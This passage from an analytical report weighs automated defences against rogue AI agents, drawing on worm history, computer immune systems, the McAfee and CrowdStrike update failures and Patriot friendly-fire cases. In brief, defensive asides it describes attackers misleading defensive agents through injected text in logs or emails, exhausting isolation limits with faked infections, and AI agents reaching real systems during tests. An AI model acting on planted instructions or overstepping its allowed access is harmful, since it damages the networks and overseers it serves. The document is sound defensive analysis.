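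However, requiring an invitation makes a self-spreading defender largely unnecessary, because an administrator who can sign an invitation can also install ordinary security software. Bontchev's most successful example is ordinary software, a company antivirus program that copies its latest version to each computer that logs in. A user who refuses the update cannot use the network. The program counts as a virus under Cohen's technical definition, but few people would call it one.

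The ability to copy itself would help a program most on neglected cameras and television boxes, where nobody is available to invite it in. The self-spreading countermeasures against rogue AI that RAND examined in 2025 face the same difficulty. A government could authorise entry to such devices by law, which would settle who was responsible. But the program could still break the devices, and a stop order would still have to reach every copy.

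### Whether machine speed is new

Security companies often argue that AI now lets attackers move at machine speed, and that only AI can stop them. *Machine Speed is a lie* (Hutchins, 2026) rejects both claims, largely by drawing on the history of worms. In 2003, the number of machines infected by the Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds, and within ten minutes the worm had reached almost every computer it could infect. In 2017, the WannaCry worm spread to somewhere between 3 and 16 million computers, but it encrypted the files on only a couple of hundred thousand because Hutchins activated its kill switch.

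AI agents are slow compared with worms such as WannaCry and Slammer. Hutchins estimates that WannaCry could have infected hundreds of machines in the time ChatGPT takes to answer "hello". The replicating agent that Palisade tested took about 50 minutes to make each copy, roughly 350 times Slammer's doubling time.

The timing model supports his claim about Slammer. The defender in the worked example needed 15 minutes even without human review, and Slammer would have finished spreading by then. Only a measure already in place, such as a patch or a blocked connection, could have stopped it.

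But the slowness of AI agents also weakens part of his argument. An automatic response that was useless against Slammer could still stop an agent that needs 20 minutes to reach the next machine, so automatic containment may be worthwhile, at least until agents become much faster.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) broadly agrees with Hutchins's main point, which is about prevention. In November 2026, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI agents. None of the weaknesses involved was new, and good security practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attacks were also noisy, which made them easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that future tools might be stealthier.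 Chismon, one of the agency's technology chiefs, had said in September that ideas for autonomous defence were not yet mature enough to rely on.

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from four AI companies accidentally reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. Most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. The agents at Hugging Face were fast, but they also depended on leaked credentials.

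Organisations do not prevent every attack they could. The patch for Blaster was available for 26 days before the worm appeared, so good practice would have stopped it. Welchia's author was responding to this failure. Faster patching also has risks. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, mentions recent outages in the United States that seem to result partly from a rush to patch flaws that AI had found. Prevention is still better because an organisation can test and undo a patch, but Hutchins is asking for a discipline that many organisations have lacked for more than twenty years.

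### When the attacker can change its method

A better reply to Hutchins than the argument about speed is that an agent, unlike the worms he describes, can change its method when a defence blocks it. His success against WannaCry in 2017 depended on every copy containing the same kill switch.

The NCSC says the new tools search exhaustively and learn instantly from their failures. Johnson describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the attacker told an agent to find a way in, without suggesting how, and the agent broke in within 90 minutes. Other analysts told him that attackers increasingly build new malicious software for each target, which makes it harder to recognise attackers by their tools.

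A change of method helps only if another way in exists. Suppose a network has 20 possible ways in, and each has an independent 5% chance of being open because somebody forgot a patch or left a password exposed. A worm that knows only one of them gets in 5% of the time. An agent that tries all 20 gets in with probability

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

To return the agent's chance to 5%, the defender must reduce the chance that any one way in is open from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 390. Ordinary measures still work against such an attacker, but the defender must apply them almost without exception. This is consistent with the NCSC's assessment. Nearly every attack it saw may have been preventable, but an organisation that did most things right could still have been a victim.

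A test published a week later suggests that doing most things right may soon offer even less protection. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network that had stronger security than the one models first defeated in April and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models named in the title broke into it in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the July intrusion, failed every time. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, so ordinary customers could not expect the same results.

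The NCSC responded by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026) warns that progress in frontier models changes the risk for every organisation. The NCSC's view in November is consistent with this warning because it concerned attacks that criminals had already carried out, mostly with cheap models. As criminals obtain better models, however, Hutchins's remedy is likely to become less sufficient.

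If prevention fails more often, organisations will need to detect and contain intruders quickly, which strengthens the case for automatic containment but not for counter-worms. An organisation can run fast containment on its own machines with software that it installed and can switch off, and an attacker's ability to change its method is no reason to send that software to machines outside the organisation.

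## Computer immune systems and defences that damaged their own hosts

Security software that an organisation chose and installed can still damage the machines it protects, much as the immune system attacks healthy tissue in autoimmunity. Clark describes defensive agents as "white blood cells". Computer scientists worked out the broader comparison between computer security and immune systems in detail in the 1990s, and they already knew that a computer immune system might attack its own host.

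### Telling self from non-self

An immune system has to recognise viruses and bacteria it has never encountered, and it does so partly by learning what belongs to the body and treating other things as foreign. T cells, a type of white blood cell, carry receptors with largely random shapes, some of which fit the body's own proteins. The body destroys most cells with such receptors in the thymus, an organ in the chest, before they can circulate.

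Forrest, Perelson and colleagues (1994), in *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer*, turned this process into a method for noticing changes to files. The method, negative selection, works as follows:

1. Cut the protected files, which count as "self", into short strings of equal length.
2. Generate random strings of the same length.
3. Discard every random string that matches a piece of self, and keep the rest as detectors.
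4. Compare the files with the detectors again and again. No detector matched the original files, so a match means that something has changed.

Two strings match if they have the same digits at enough neighbouring positions. In one of the paper's examples, self consists of 1011, 0111, 0011 and 0000, and two neighbouring positions are enough. The random string 1100 ends in the same two digits as 0000, so the program discards it. The string 1101 matches none of the four and becomes a detector. If a virus later changed 0000 to 1100, the first three digits would match this detector, and the match would trigger an alarm.

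The detectors contain no information about known viruses, so they can notice new ones, but they will miss some. If *m* is the chance that one detector matches a random new string, and *N* is the number of detectors, the chance that all of them miss it is

(1 − *m*)ᴺ.

In the paper's main experiment, each string had 32 binary digits and a match required eight neighbouring ones, which makes *m* about 0.0502. With 46 detectors, the chance of a miss is

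(1 − 0.0502)⁴⁶ ≈ 0.094,

or 9.4%. Doubling the number of detectors would reduce it to about 0.9%. The formula proved somewhat optimistic. When the researchers protected 128 strings, they had to generate about 35,000 random strings to obtain 46 detectors, and these missed 15.7% of changes. Discarding so many candidates probably left detectors that resembled one another. Real viruses were easier to catch because they change many strings at once, and ten detectors caught one such virus in every trial.

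Each computer generates its own detectors, so a virus that gets past one machine faces a different set on the next. If five machines each have a 9.4% chance of missing it, the chance that all five miss it is less than 1 in 100,000.

### When self changes

Software updates also change files, and negative selection cannot distinguish an update from a virus. If the new strings in an update are as unpredictable as those in a virus, the 46 detectors that catch about 90.6% of malicious strings will also flag about 90.6% of harmless ones. A computer that receives 200 updates for every virus would raise about 200 false alarms for each real one. Adding detectors does not change that ratio once nearly everything new sets off an alarm. Forrest and colleagues therefore recommended the method for data that rarely change.

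The program could generate new detectors after each update, but it would then accept any virus hidden in the update as part of self. Someone would first have to establish that the update was clean, which is what the detectors were meant to do.

In *A Biologically Inspired Immune System for Computers*, Kephart argued that a computer immune system should not reject software just because it is unfamiliar. A body's chemistry stays much the same for life, so its immune system can reject harmless foreign material with little harm to the body. Transplants and blood transfusions are exceptions, but they are too recent to have affected evolution. Computer users install new programs all the time, so Kephart wanted the system to presume they were harmless. He warned that a false alarm could do much more harm than a virus, since it might lead users to delete good programs or give up on protection.

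His design for IBM therefore collected more evidence before acting. If a file changed or a program behaved suspiciously, the system scanned for known viruses. If it found none, it set out decoy programs whose only purpose was to attract infection, so a modified decoy almost certainly meant an unknown virus. The system then extracted a signature, a short sequence of bytes that identified the virus and was unlikely to occur in legitimate software. IBM tested the signatures against half a gigabyte of ordinary programs, and a human expert checked the instructions for repairing infected files before customers received them.

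This automation let one half-time expert do work for which some competitors employed a dozen or more analysts. IBM soon wanted to work faster. *An immune system for cyberspace* (Kephart, Sorkin and Swimmer, 1997) described a system that could derive and deploy a cure within minutes, which would leave little time for an expert to check it.

Danger theory offers another way to avoid attacking unfamiliar but harmless programs. The immunologist Polly Matzinger proposed in 1994 that the immune system responds mainly to signs of damage, such as substances released by dying cells, rather than to foreignness. According to *Immuno Inspired Autonomic System for Cyber Defense*, her theory implies that the body distinguishes only "some self from some non-self". A computer defence built on this idea would leave an unfamiliar program alone unless there were also signs of damage nearby, such as files disappearing.

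Suppose a company installs 1,000 new programs, one of them malicious, and its detector flags 90% of unfamiliar programs. It raises about 900 alarms. If only 2% of the harmless programs happen to run while there are signs of damage, a defence that requires both a flag and signs of damage raises about 18 false alarms. This defence can still catch the malicious program, but only after the damage has begun, and it may miss a thief who quietly copies data. Microsoft's automatic containment similarly acts only when several signals coincide.

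### McAfee's update of April 2010

On 21 April 2010 the security company McAfee sent its customers new virus signatures. One was meant to catch a virus that attacks Windows system files, but it also matched svchost.exe, a legitimate file that many basic Windows services need. On computers running Windows XP Service Pack 3, McAfee's software quarantined or deleted the file, and the computers then restarted repeatedly or lost their network connections. *Buggy McAfee Security Update Takes Down Windows XP Machines* (Prince, 2010) reported that emergency rooms in Rhode Island were turning away patients without traumatic injuries.

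McAfee first said that the update had passed its quality tests. It later blamed a recent change to its test environment, according to IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe*. According to 404 Tech Support's *Follow-up* (2010), which is based on a talk by a McAfee engineer, an experienced employee had altered the test environment to match the computers of a government defence customer, and nobody had restored it. McAfee therefore did not test the update on a standard Windows XP Service Pack 3 computer.

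McAfee released the update at 9 a.m. Eastern time. By 1:56 p.m. it had announced the file's removal from the servers for corporate customers, according to Krebs on Security (2010). McAfee could not quickly recall the file because it had distributed copies to many servers. Many organisations on the US West Coast escaped because it was still early morning there.

McAfee's central management tool had sped up the spread of the faulty file through company networks. Bruneau (2010) explained in *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* that the tool could not undo the damage because the affected computers had lost their connections to it. In most cases, somebody had to go to each computer, start it in safe mode (a reduced version of Windows for repairs) and restore the missing file. The head of a technology company estimated that this would take 30 minutes per machine. McAfee would not say how many machines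 had failed, but outside guesses ran as high as 300,000. Repairing that many would have taken 150,000 hours, about as many as 75 people work in a year.

### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, runs partly in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. From there it can monitor activity across the computer and block malicious programs, but a crash in the kernel stops the whole computer. Falcon also loads early when the computer starts, to stop malware that loads early too.

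CrowdStrike regularly sends Falcon small files that describe suspicious behaviour to look for. Its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of these files caused the crash. A new type of pattern had 21 fields, but Falcon supplied values for only 20. This did no harm at first, because every pattern accepted any value in the last field, so Falcon did not need to look for the missing one. On 19 July CrowdStrike released a pattern that required a specific value in field 21. Falcon tried to read past the end of its list of 20 values, and Windows crashed.

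A single test with a specific value in field 21 would have exposed the mistake, but all 12 automated test cases used a wildcard there. CrowdStrike had another program that checked new patterns before release, but it was written on the wrong assumption that Falcon would supply 21 values. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company also trusted the process because four earlier patterns of the same type had worked. Those four also had wildcards in field 21, so their success was no evidence that the field worked.

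CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that about 8.5 million computers had received it by then. Airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency services had failures, and Fortune 500 companies alone lost more than $5 billion (Geller, 2026).

Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it, but many of the others crashed each time they started, before they could download a correction. The fix was to start each machine in safe mode and delete the file, as GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices* described. Microsoft released a repair tool that staff could carry between machines on a USB stick. Ten days after the crash, about 99% of Falcon installations were back online.

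Neither failure involved misaligned AI. McAfee's software worked as designed but had been given a bad signature, and CrowdStrike says the faulty file was separate from Falcon's AI models. Still, the fifth premise of the argument about rogue agents covers ordinary failure as well as misalignment, and both programs did enormous damage even though they had no aims of their own.

### Why one mistake reached so many machines

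Both products had enough privilege to disable the computers they ran on. Their errors stopped the machines and removed the usual means of repairing them remotely, whereas an error in a word processor would have lost people some work.

The copies were also identical. Suppose that 300,000 computers each have a 1% chance of failing because they mistake a Windows file for a virus. If every computer generates its own detectors, as Forrest and colleagues proposed, about 3,000 will fail. If all of them use the same signature, there is a 99% chance that none fails and a 1% chance that they all do. The average is 3,000 failures in both cases, but a company can cope with losing 1% of its computers far more easily than with losing all of them. Variety did limit the CrowdStrike outage, since more than 99% of Windows machines were unaffected, most of them presumably because they ran other security products.

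CrowdStrike could have limited the damage further by releasing the file in stages. The table is based on the assumption that CrowdStrike would have noticed the crashes and stopped the release as quickly as it did in July.

| Method of release | Computers that crash | Extra wait for the rest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone at once | 8.5 million | None |
| 1% first, then a two-hour pause | 85,000 | Two hours |
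| 0.1% first, then a two-hour pause | 8,500 | Two hours |

CrowdStrike already released new versions of Falcon itself in stages, first to its own machines, then to early adopters, and then to everyone. Customers could also stay one or two versions behind. The company exempted the pattern files from this process because they contained data rather than code and were meant to counter new threats quickly. But the data determined what the code did, so changing the data could be as dangerous as changing the code.

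AI agents would make this mistake easier to repeat. A company might test a new model for weeks but change its written instructions in an afternoon, even though either change could alter the behaviour of every copy.

The need for speed does not justify the exemption in this case. CrowdStrike had built a fast channel for emergencies but was using it for routine work. The July file was meant to gather information about possible new attack techniques, and a two-hour wait would probably have done very little harm.

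### What CrowdStrike and Microsoft changed

CrowdStrike corrected the immediate fault within weeks. Falcon now checks that it is not reading past the end of the list, and the company tests each field with specific values. It releases new patterns to a small group of machines first, then to successively larger groups. By July 2025, according to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025), Falcon could also detect that a computer was crashing repeatedly and move it into a safe mode without human help.

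Customers can now set different update schedules for test machines, office computers and critical systems, or keep a system on a particular version of the pattern files. A hospital, for example, can wait until others have tried an update. McAfee gave similar advice in 2010. 404 Tech Support summarised it as letting somebody else suffer, and asked what would happen if everybody delayed. In that case, faults would go unnoticed until the delay ended. A vendor can avoid this by choosing which machines receive an update first, preferably starting with its own.

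Microsoft said it would require security companies to release updates gradually, and it built a feature that can remotely repair computers that fail to start. Its most ambitious change lets security products run outside the kernel, where a crash need not stop the whole machine. In *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), Microsoft promised selected security companies a preview of this system that July. The system became generally available on 17 November 2026, according to Microsoft's *What's next*.

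Moving security software out of the kernel has drawbacks. Pavel Yosifovich, a specialist in Windows, told Geller that a program in the kernel can stop a malicious process before it does anything, while one outside it may detect the process too late. Jeff Tang, a security consultant, pointed out that outside the kernel the defence has no more power than the malware, which can try to shut it down. Running in the kernel helped protect Falcon from malware, but it also made the outage much harder to repair. Tamper resistance, meaning features that stop an attacker from disabling a defence, can therefore conflict with correctability.

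The slow move out of the kernel supports the fourth premise, that authority is hard to take back, more strongly than the products examined earlier did. Microsoft's alternative reached general release nearly 28 months after the outage. A year after the outage, CrowdStrike was still calling kernel access critical, although it was also working with Microsoft on the new system. Tony Anscombe of ESET, which is helping to develop that system, expects some security software to remain in the kernel. Falcon kept its authority without resisting removal, because customers depended on protection that vendors could not easily provide another way.

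### How an attacker could provoke a false positive

McAfee and CrowdStrike made their own mistakes, but an attacker could try to cause similar ones. An attacker without permission to delete a harmless file or disconnect a trusted machine could make the file look malicious or the machine look like the source of an attack. A defensive agent that has that permission may then delete the file or disconnect the machine.

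Kephart recognised this danger in his plan for a "kill signal". A computer that found a virus would remove it and send its neighbours the information they needed to do the same. Infected neighbours would pass the signal on. He had not yet built this part of the system, and he wanted to study safeguards against false signals, which might come from errors, software bugs or malicious users.

Because a computer passes the signal on only if it finds an infection, most false signals should die out. Suppose that each computer alerts *k* neighbours, and that each neighbour has a chance *f* of wrongly concluding that it is infected. One mistaken computer then produces *kf* more on average. If *k* is 10 and *f* is 5%, *kf* is 0.5, and the signal misleads an average of

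1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2

computers, including the first. Above *kf* = 1, it can spread through the whole network. The worst case is a signature that matches a file every computer has. Then *f* is 1, and every computer that receives the false signal confirms it and passes it on. McAfee's signature would have behaved like this on a network of Windows XP Service Pack 3 machines, and an attacker would look for something similar.

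An AI agent might avoid that mistake. It could recognise svchost.exe as part of Windows, or suspect a false alarm when thousands of computers reported the same virus within minutes of an update. But an agent also reads logs, emails and file names, some of which an attacker may have written. That text could mislead the agent about what had happened, or contain instructions that the agent follows as though they came from its operators. Text that fools one copy of the agent may also fool every other copy that uses the same model.

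Digital signatures can show that an update really came from CrowdStrike, but an intruder who controls a computer can make it sign and send false reports. An agent should therefore look for confirmation from a source the intruder is unlikely to control, such as network equipment, before it takes disruptive action.

The hourly limit on isolations suggested earlier also reduces the damage if an attacker still manages to fool the agent. If the limit is 50 laptops an hour and each isolation costs $300, the agent could do at most $15,000 of damage in the first hour. But an attacker who knew the limit could fake 50 infections to use it up and then begin the real attack. Reaching the limit should therefore alert a person who can raise it or stop the agent.

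Agents can also destroy legitimate data unprovoked, as the 290 reports of damaged files discussed earlier illustrate. Those reports do not show how often a defensive agent would do so. Such damage could be harder to notice when a defensive agent causes it, because deleting files and disconnecting machines would be part of its normal work.

### Where the comparison with a body fails

Kephart notes that when a T cell kills an infected cell, the virus was usually about to destroy that cell anyway, and other cells can do the dead cell's job. But each program on a personal computer has a different function, and a user without a backup may be unable to replace it, so Kephart preferred to repair infected programs where possible.

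Some modern systems are closer to a body in that they can lose a part and replace it. A company that runs a website on 200 interchangeable servers loses 0.5% of its capacity if an agent wrongly shuts one down, and can start a replacement within minutes. *Principles of a Computer Immune System* (Somayaji, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 1997) includes disposability among the features that computers should borrow from immune systems. An agent could reasonably have more freedom to shut down one of those servers than to touch a hospital's only patient database, as long as it could not shut down all 200 at once.

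An immune system also has no operator. Doctors can suppress it with drugs, but they cannot instruct it to spare a particular organ or to report what it has just attacked. A company needs to be able to do both with a defensive agent, and biology offers no model for who should give the orders or how to deliver them to an agent that has just cut off the network.

Somayaji and colleagues also list having no trusted components as a desirable feature, so that the failure of any one part cannot compromise the whole. This is difficult to reconcile with human control, because an operator's order to stop works only if every copy of the agent trusts it. An attacker who could forge that order could switch off the entire defence.

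## Air-defence weapons with automatic modes

Unlike an immune system, an air-defence battery has an operator. Since the early 1970s, armed forces have let computers make some firing decisions because incoming missiles leave people only seconds or minutes to respond. No other automated defence has such a long record of people handing over decisions for lack of time.

### What an operator can veto

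The Patriot missile system, which entered service with the US Army in 1984, has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes both, drawing on its author's more than 35 years of work on the system, mostly as an Army psychologist. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. An operator can also abort a missile in flight. Switching to automatic moves the operator from in the loop to on the loop and leaves them few ways to influence which targets the system chooses, so their veto is mostly all or nothing.

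The US Navy's Aegis system, which links a warship's radar, computers and missiles, lets a crew fire by hand or set rules in advance. In the most automatic mode, the system fires at anything that fits the rules unless someone stops it. A captain could allow automatic fire at fast, low-flying missiles and still decide personally whether to fire at aircraft.

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. There was little at that altitude to hit by mistake, and in a nuclear war commanders would have accepted almost any risk. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where aircraft fly. Early studies that Hawley worked on suggested that the automatic mode was unsuitable for use against aircraft, and the Army at first told crews not to use it that way.

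Crews used the automatic mode in the 1991 Gulf War against Iraqi Scud missiles, which flew too fast for a person to manage each shot. There were reports of near misses with friendly aircraft but no accidents, and the Army was confident afterwards. Hawley warned against relying on the automatic mode in a 1992 paper. The Army kept using it and reduced its crews' training and experience.

### The British Tornado

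In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to its base, killing both airmen. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, so the battery's crew believed they were the target. They had about a minute to decide. They sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, got no reply and fired.

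The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found eight contributory factors, most of which predated that minute. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification signal. Its communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the battery's crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world, but the inquiry thought they should have covered only the threat from Iraq. The criteria were so broad that an aircraft descending towards its own airfield met them.

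The Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, and had spent little time on false alarms. If the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, though it is hard to ask people to wait when they think a missile is coming at them. Delay can improve the evidence, and a suspicious login may likewise look innocent a few minutes later. The earlier rule for acting without approval omits this benefit because it treats delay only as harmful.

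US Central Command blamed the Tornado's failed identification equipment and found no negligence, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the missile crew had followed their rules, which makes the case more worrying. In the British account, the crew launched the missile, so a human was apparently in the loop, but the people who wrote the criteria and the rules had already settled most of the decision.

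### The US Navy F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before each shot. They left Patriot in automatic mode but put its launchers on standby, so it could not fire until someone made the launchers ready.

Less than two weeks later, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready status to prepare for firing. Hawley writes that the officer either did not know or had forgotten that the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The missile searched for a target with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

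The new safeguard failed because its user misunderstood what releasing it would do. Security teams could make the same mistake. If a team pauses a defensive agent that has 50 machines queued for isolation, the analyst who resumes it may unintentionally approve isolating all 50.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, who could still have aborted the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

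### Two mistakes in eleven engagements

Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Defense Science Board (2005), a report by a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, lists eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the missiles did damage. This is the best evidence so far for the second premise, that defenders who wait for review lose. Even Hawley accepts that people cannot control each shot against a large missile attack.

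But 2 of Patriot's 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft, an 18% rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. The cause was partly the same base-rate problem that produces many false alerts in security operations centres. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down about 1 in 20,500. With nine real missiles to engage, it would have needed to shoot down fewer than one friendly aircraft per 450,000 or so sorties to keep mistakes below 1% of engagements.

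Under the earlier rule, 9 real targets in 11 would justify firing every time if a missile that got through did more than about 22% of the harm of shooting down a friendly aircraft. The 9-in-11 average combines engagements under two different permissions. The batteries could fire at ballistic missiles, which made up all nine real targets, and could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, but had no general air-defence role. On these counts, the self-defence permission led to only one engagement in the whole campaign, which killed the crew of the Tornado.

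The board blamed poor identification equipment, weak links between air-defence systems and a largely automatic way of operating that suited heavy missile attacks better than airspace with many friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control.

Hawley doubts that this is enough, because people are bad at supervising a machine that rarely needs them. He quotes a general who described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Army already required "positive human control", but in Hawley's experience that could mean little more than having somebody in the seat, which is nominal oversight of a weapon whose mistakes kill people. By 2017 the Army had added similar incidents to its training and encouraged crews to question the system's classifications. But it had not lengthened the training much, and crews still made such mistakes when tests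 departed from the script.

### Iran Air 655

People can also misjudge a target when the machine's data are correct. On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, a cruiser with the Aegis system, was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The crew mistook it for an attacking F-14 fighter. The captain gave permission to fire, and the ship shot down Iran Air 655, killing all 290 people on board.

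The Navy's investigators found from the ship's recordings that Aegis had tracked the airliner climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code. Crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship, and one reported a military code that probably came from another aircraft. The mistake about altitude was easier to make because the displays gave altitude as a number without showing whether it was rising or falling. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

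Automation bias may help to explain the shooting down of the Tornado, but the crew of the Vincennes believed something that their own instruments contradicted. An automatic rule that used the recorded altitude and transponder code might have spared the airliner, though this is far from certain because the same captain would have chosen the rule while expecting an attack.

The captain of the USS Sides, a frigate nearby, was following the same aircraft and correctly decided that it was no threat. Unlike the crew of the Vincennes, he was not in the middle of a gun battle. Another approval from the same room on the Vincennes would probably have changed nothing. A defender who wants a useful second opinion should therefore get it from somebody outside the immediate fight, with their own view of the data.

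### The exception in Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012, sets US policy on autonomous weapons. The latest published version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Senior officials must normally approve such a weapon before formal development and again before it enters service.

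The directive exempts some defensive weapons from this senior review. To qualify, a weapon must be operator-supervised, meaning it is designed so that an operator can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. It may select only materiel (objects rather than people) as targets, and only for local defence against attacks that are time-critical or that try to overwhelm the defence with numbers. Exempt weapons still need testing, legal review, trained operators and clear procedures for switching them off. They must also keep each engagement within the time and area the commander intended. If they cannot, they must stop or get the operator's input.

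The definition of supervision is about what a weapon's design allows. Patriot seems to have met it on the night it shot down the F/A-18, because someone could have aborted the missile. Whether a person will understand the situation in time depends on their training and information, which the directive requires but cannot guarantee.

The exception has grown since 2012:

| | 2012 version | 2023 version |
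| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible targets | Anything except people | Materiel |
| What the weapon may defend | Crewed installations and platforms, such as ships | The same, plus uncrewed vehicles and vessels deployed on operations |
| Where the weapon may be | At the installation or on board the platform | Also elsewhere, connected by a network |

In 2012 the directive's exception covered weapons that protected people from attacks that left no time to think. By 2023 it also covered machines that protect other machines, and "local" no longer required the weapon to be where the attack was. The ban on selecting people as targets did not loosen. Human Rights Watch (2023), which considers the directive inadequate, says that the 2023 version did not radically change the policy. That may be right for the document as a whole, but the changes to the exception matter for the argument about rogue agents.

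The directive may change again, because on 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive has never before had a fixed revision cycle. The deadline passed on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so it is unclear whether the exception has changed again.

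The same memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, but it also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or substantially alter a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This is sensible because a supplier could otherwise switch off a weapon in wartime. However, a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault in its own model also needs the government's approval before it can disable or substantially alter the model.

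Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the Secretary of Defense that a hasty update could lead to more friendly-fire incidents. He also warned that an adversary might deliberately provoke such incidents to make host countries withdraw permission for US bases. This is the military counterpart of tricking security software into attacking its own network.

### Whether automatic fire stayed an exception

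The use of Patriot's automatic mode expanded more in practice than it did in the written rules. In 1984 the Army told crews to avoid the mode. By 2003 the Army was relying on it, in a war where friendly aircraft flew more than 4,000 sorties for every enemy missile. The Army needed the mode because ballistic missiles are so fast, but their speed doesn't explain why it cut training or told crews to trust the system without question. Hawley attributes both decisions to complacency after Patriot's apparent success in 1991.

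Taking the authority back was easier than the fourth premise implies. After a Patriot unit shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force, which had operational control over the Patriot units, forbade them to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a unit to ask permission, so the order effectively removed Patriot from the campaign. Iraq happened to launch no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

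It helped that a separate organisation, whose aircraft were also at risk, had the power to impose the ban. A company has no such outside check if its security team both runs a defensive agent and judges its performance. The ban also could not restore lost skills. The Army admitted in a briefing, reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that after 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles, Patriot officers had lost some of the skills needed to track everything else in the air.

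Drones are creating new pressure to act quickly. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to treat delays in approving counter-drone requests as operational risks (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*). A corrected version of the guidance, dated 5 November, has them record each delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a task force (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). These memos concern approvals to buy and use equipment, not automatic firing. But if officials have to report every refusal and need not report hasty approvals in the same way, so that they record *L* in the earlier rule but not *C*, they will tend to approve.

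The Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, so the public record does not show how often it relies on the exception (DefenseScoop, 2026).

### How far this applies to computer networks

The directive does not apply to AI agents defending computer networks, because it explicitly excludes autonomous cyberspace capabilities. The practical limits on air defence are also hard to reproduce in software. A Patriot battery can reach only the airspace around it and eventually runs out of missiles, whereas a defensive agent with an administrator's credentials can reach every machine that accepts them and can repeat the same mistake without using anything up.

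Targets are also harder to define in network defence. Automatic fire worked best against targets such as ballistic missiles, which have a speed and path that no airliner shares. The category of anti-radiation missiles was vaguer, and the system placed a friendly Tornado aircraft in it. Most signs of a network intrusion are vaguer still, because intruders use the same tools as administrators. Identification checks are also less useful in a network, because an intruder with a stolen password can pass them. The Tornado's problem was that it could not answer the identification query even though it was friendly.

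A missile attack also ends within minutes, and the crew can then put the launchers on standby, whereas an intrusion has no clear end.

However, a defensive agent can usually choose a reversible action, whereas the loss of the Tornado was permanent. A security team can therefore reasonably automate on weaker evidence than an air-defence crew, provided it builds in the limits that a missile battery has by nature. Besides the hourly limit on isolations suggested earlier, the team could restrict the agent to a fixed list of machines and make its authority expire at the end of each day unless somebody outside the team renews it.

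## Escalation between automated systems in markets, war games and cyberspace

An automated defence, unlike a missile, reacts when another system acts against it. Each response gives the other system something new to respond to, so two automated defences can drive each other to extremes even though each follows a reasonable rule.

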